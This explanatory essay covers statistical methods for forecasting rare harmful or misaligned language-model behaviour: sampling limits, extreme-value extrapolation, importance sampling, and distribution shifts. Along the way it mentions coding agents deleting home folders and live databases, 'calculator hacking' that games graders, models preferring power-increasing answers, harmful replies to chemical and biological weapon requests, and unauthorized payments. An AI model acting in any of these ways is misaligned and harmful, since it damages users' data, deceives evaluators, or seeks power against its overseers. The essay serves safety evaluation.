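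Language models are intrinsically unpredictable because they normally choose each token at random, according to probabilities they calculate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when the team sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Since neither the model nor the request changed between replies, a forecaster can at best give the probability that a reply will be harmful.

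GPT-5.6's file deletions are an example of instance unpredictability. Most of a coding agent's mistakes waste only minutes, but a few erase a home folder or a live database. A developer could estimate the rate of destructive actions correctly and still not know who will lose what, or when. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so it was extrinsically unpredictable to anyone who relied on past rates.

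After a single extreme incident, a developer can't tell whether it was a rare draw from the old distribution or the start of a new one. Hendry and Mizon look at whether more extreme outcomes follow. In any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of an outcome at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. For two independent outcomes in a row, it is at most 1 in 10,000, so a cluster of them suggests that the mean has moved. But this calculation applies to one distribution at a time, and a developer who monitors hundreds of behaviors should expect an occasional extreme value in several of them even without a shift.

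Explaining a shift afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. Once OpenAI had identified calculator hacking, it could write a grader to count instances in later models. Similarly, Hendry and Mizon note that oil prices help explain past inflation but are at least as hard to forecast as inflation.

### How much a large test can miss

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and say that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain it. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the test is:

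1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations. A test of one million similar conversations would miss the failure about 90% of the time, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day.

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would have at least one failure.

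| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure | Upper limit after no failures, per 100,000 | Failures allowed by that limit in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 63% | 0.03 | 300 |
| 30 million | 95% | 0.01 | 100 |

A test of a million conversations can find no failures even if the model would fail 3,000 times in a billion. That failure rate may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are deleted databases.

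The limit also holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues set a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 for their audit of GPT-5.4 traffic, where the rule of three would have given about 0.43. They also allowed for as many as ten new types of misbehavior.

They suggest that future simulations could use stratified sampling, which means including more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1% of conversations let an agent change files, and the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in these. It then occurs in one of every 100,000 such conversations, so a test of a million of them should contain about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate in the test by 1% gives the rate for all traffic. The method works well if the developer knows which conversations are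 risky, but it doesn't make rare failures in the other 99% any easier to find.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A query that gets a harmless reply in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that the test itself did not produce. Their method has five steps:

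1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand test queries.
2. For each query, estimate its elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

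The result is a forecast of the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query among *n*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three standard patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, and it often fitted their data.

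For example, suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the most dangerous of 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the most dangerous of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000 and 6.5% for the most dangerous of a million. A developer who had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

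Deployment can also be risky when no single query is. If each query gets one reply, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues calculate this total risk by drawing the probabilities from the test results and, for the highest values, from the fitted line.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Most of the tests were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for these instructions. The team then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of replies.

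These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually informative but sometimes far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

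Forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. When the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 to 500 replies per query, the team could detect only fairly high probabilities, so the values had less room to vary.

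The team also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how many of these prompts would make Claude prefer a misaligned answer on a multiple-choice question, such as one that increased its own power. Their forecasts from test sets in which no prompt had done so were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for forecasts based on the bell curve.

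A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more is too imprecise for choosing between two similar models. It can still be useful when the test found no failures, because that result does not indicate whether the first failure will come after 10,000 queries or 10 billion. However, the evidence covers deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and a real product may require extrapolating much further from the same ten points.

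Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users put new models to new uses.

### Newer ways to measure rare failures

The method of Jones and colleagues needs an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating it by sampling from the model directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that the alteration made 1,000 times as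 probable counts as a thousandth of a reply.

The team could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would produce a harmful reply in only about one of every 20 tests of that size. Overall, the team's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the team needed access to the model's weights and depended on a language model to judge which replies were harmful.

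They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around the tested model's safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous wording. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore give a rate of harmful replies far from the rate users will get with their own wordings.

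Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from new queries using the share of test queries below a chosen risk level. If 99.9% of queries are below it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. These forecasts were accurate when the team randomly assigned 30% of the rephrased requests to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. But nearly every request in the simulated deployment also appeared in the test with different wording, so the two sets were more alike than a developer could expect in practice.

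Outside researchers who can't access a model's weights can still estimate how often rare behavior occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts with a fixed random procedure, keep those that cause the most extreme replies, create variations of them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds lead to behavior with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The team used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

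Their probabilities varied substantially with the procedure that generated the prompts, even for the same model. They therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

Researchers are still uncertain how well the altered models reproduce natural failures. Xun and colleagues generated a billion replies from a small model and labeled simple behaviors such as swearing, with probabilities from about 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. They then compared these natural examples with those produced by various methods, including that of Angell and colleagues. No method produced realistic examples with little computation. Special prompts and altered activations needed little computation, but their examples stayed very different from the natural ones even with more. Training on natural examples worked better, but a developer must first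 find those examples, which takes about 100,000 replies per example for the rarest behaviors. If an altered model seldom produces some kinds of failure, importance sampling may miss them and give too low an estimate.

### Why more samples do not help with a shift

Suppose a coding agent can write to a live database in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 conversations where it has that access. The overall rate of catastrophes is 1 in 10 million conversations. If the developer then adds a feature that makes access easier, and the share of conversations with access rises to 1 in 100, the overall rate becomes 1 in 100,000. Even a perfect estimate from the old traffic would now be too low by a factor of 100. Collecting ten times as much old traffic would make the developer more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

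A developer who can predict the new share can correct this forecast, because old conversations still show how often the agent fails when it has access. This correction doesn't work for a new tool, because the agent never had access to it in old conversations. For example, a chatbot that had no way to make payments couldn't make unauthorized ones, so a million of its old conversations would put no upper limit on the rate of unauthorized payments once it gains that ability. Williams and colleagues warn that even stratified sampling will be insufficient if old conversations don't prompt the model to use its new abilities.

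Replaying old conversations with the payment tool switched on could show whether the model makes payments nobody requested, but not how it handles a request to pay a bill. The chatbot couldn't make payments during those conversations, so nobody asked it to.

A new behavior can appear in a familiar situation. Users had long asked ChatGPT questions that involved arithmetic, so replaying older conversations was enough to reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Forecasting is hardest when both the behavior and the situation are new.

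A developer can search directly for rare or previously unseen failures, for example by optimizing prompts until the model makes an unauthorized payment in a simulated bank. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search may therefore show that a failure is possible but not how common it will be. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The forecasts would then be less vulnerable to changes in queries, because they would be based on queries from current users.

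### Forecasting a break before it happens

The remaining possibility is to predict the shift itself. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, explain their six conditions using the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An undersea earthquake caused it, so it was predictable once the earthquake had struck. Sensors could have given advance warning, and scientists understood well how to calculate arrival times from the sensor data. But only the Pacific had such sensors then, so forecasters lacked the information when they needed it. The Indian Ocean has them now, and forecasts of when and where a wave will arrive have fairly small errors.

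The three economists acknowledge that economics has no comparable success. Some warning signs were public before the financial crisis of 2007, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing by banks. Others, including huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, became known only later. The crisis also depended on decisions that officials had not yet made, such as letting Lehman Brothers fail.

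A developer is in a better position for changes it plans itself, but not for changes that come from its users.

| Condition | A tool the developer plans to add | A new use that customers invent |
|---|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Yes | Sometimes |
| Relevant information exists | Yes, in the launch plan | Perhaps, in what users already request |
| The forecaster has it in time | Yes, if the testers know the plan | Seldom before release |
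| The forecasting model uses it | Only if the tests include the tool | Seldom |
| There is a workable way to select the model | Partly, from earlier tool launches | No |
| The forecast is accurate enough to be useful | Uncertain until people use the tool | Unlikely |

The third condition can fail even inside one company. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry separate the "normal forces" in a forecasting model from the "break drivers" that cause sudden shifts, and information about break drivers may come from a different kind of source. For British money demand, the normal forces were incomes and prices, and the break driver was the Banking Act of 1984. A forecaster would have found the Act in legal news, not economic data. A developer's break drivers include launch dates, default settings and agreements with other companies, and the people who run the safety tests may not see any of these.

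Whether a break is predictable also depends on what the observer knows. The economists imagine a Maori on the coast of New Zealand in October 1769, who had no way to foresee Captain Cook's arrival, and an observer on the Moon with a good telescope, who could have watched the ship approach. Similarly, an outside evaluator who tests a model without knowing that it will soon be able to make payments has no way to foresee a break caused by that change.

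The last three conditions are hard to meet even for a planned change. The developer knows exactly when it will add the tool but has never observed the tool's effect. Earlier launches are an uncertain guide because even a familiar change can affect two models differently, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did.

The developer can learn part of the effect by running the new model with the new tool in a realistic simulation, but it also has to guess what people will ask for. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry suggest looking for early signs of a break in frequently updated sources such as internet searches and prediction markets. Similarly, a developer could look at requests its current model has to turn down. If thousands of users already ask a chatbot to pay their bills, those conversations are a better starting point for a simulation than a random sample of old traffic. They will still leave out people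 who never thought of asking and attackers who start looking for weaknesses only once the tool exists.

A forecast of a break can also look wrong because someone acted on it. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compare this to a driver who has a car's brakes repaired shortly before an emergency stop and doesn't complain to the garage that the predicted accident never happened. A developer may predict that a model will make unauthorized payments, require the user to approve each payment, and then observe almost no unauthorized ones. To find out whether the prediction was right, the developer would have to keep testing the model without the approval step, in a simulated bank where no real money can move.
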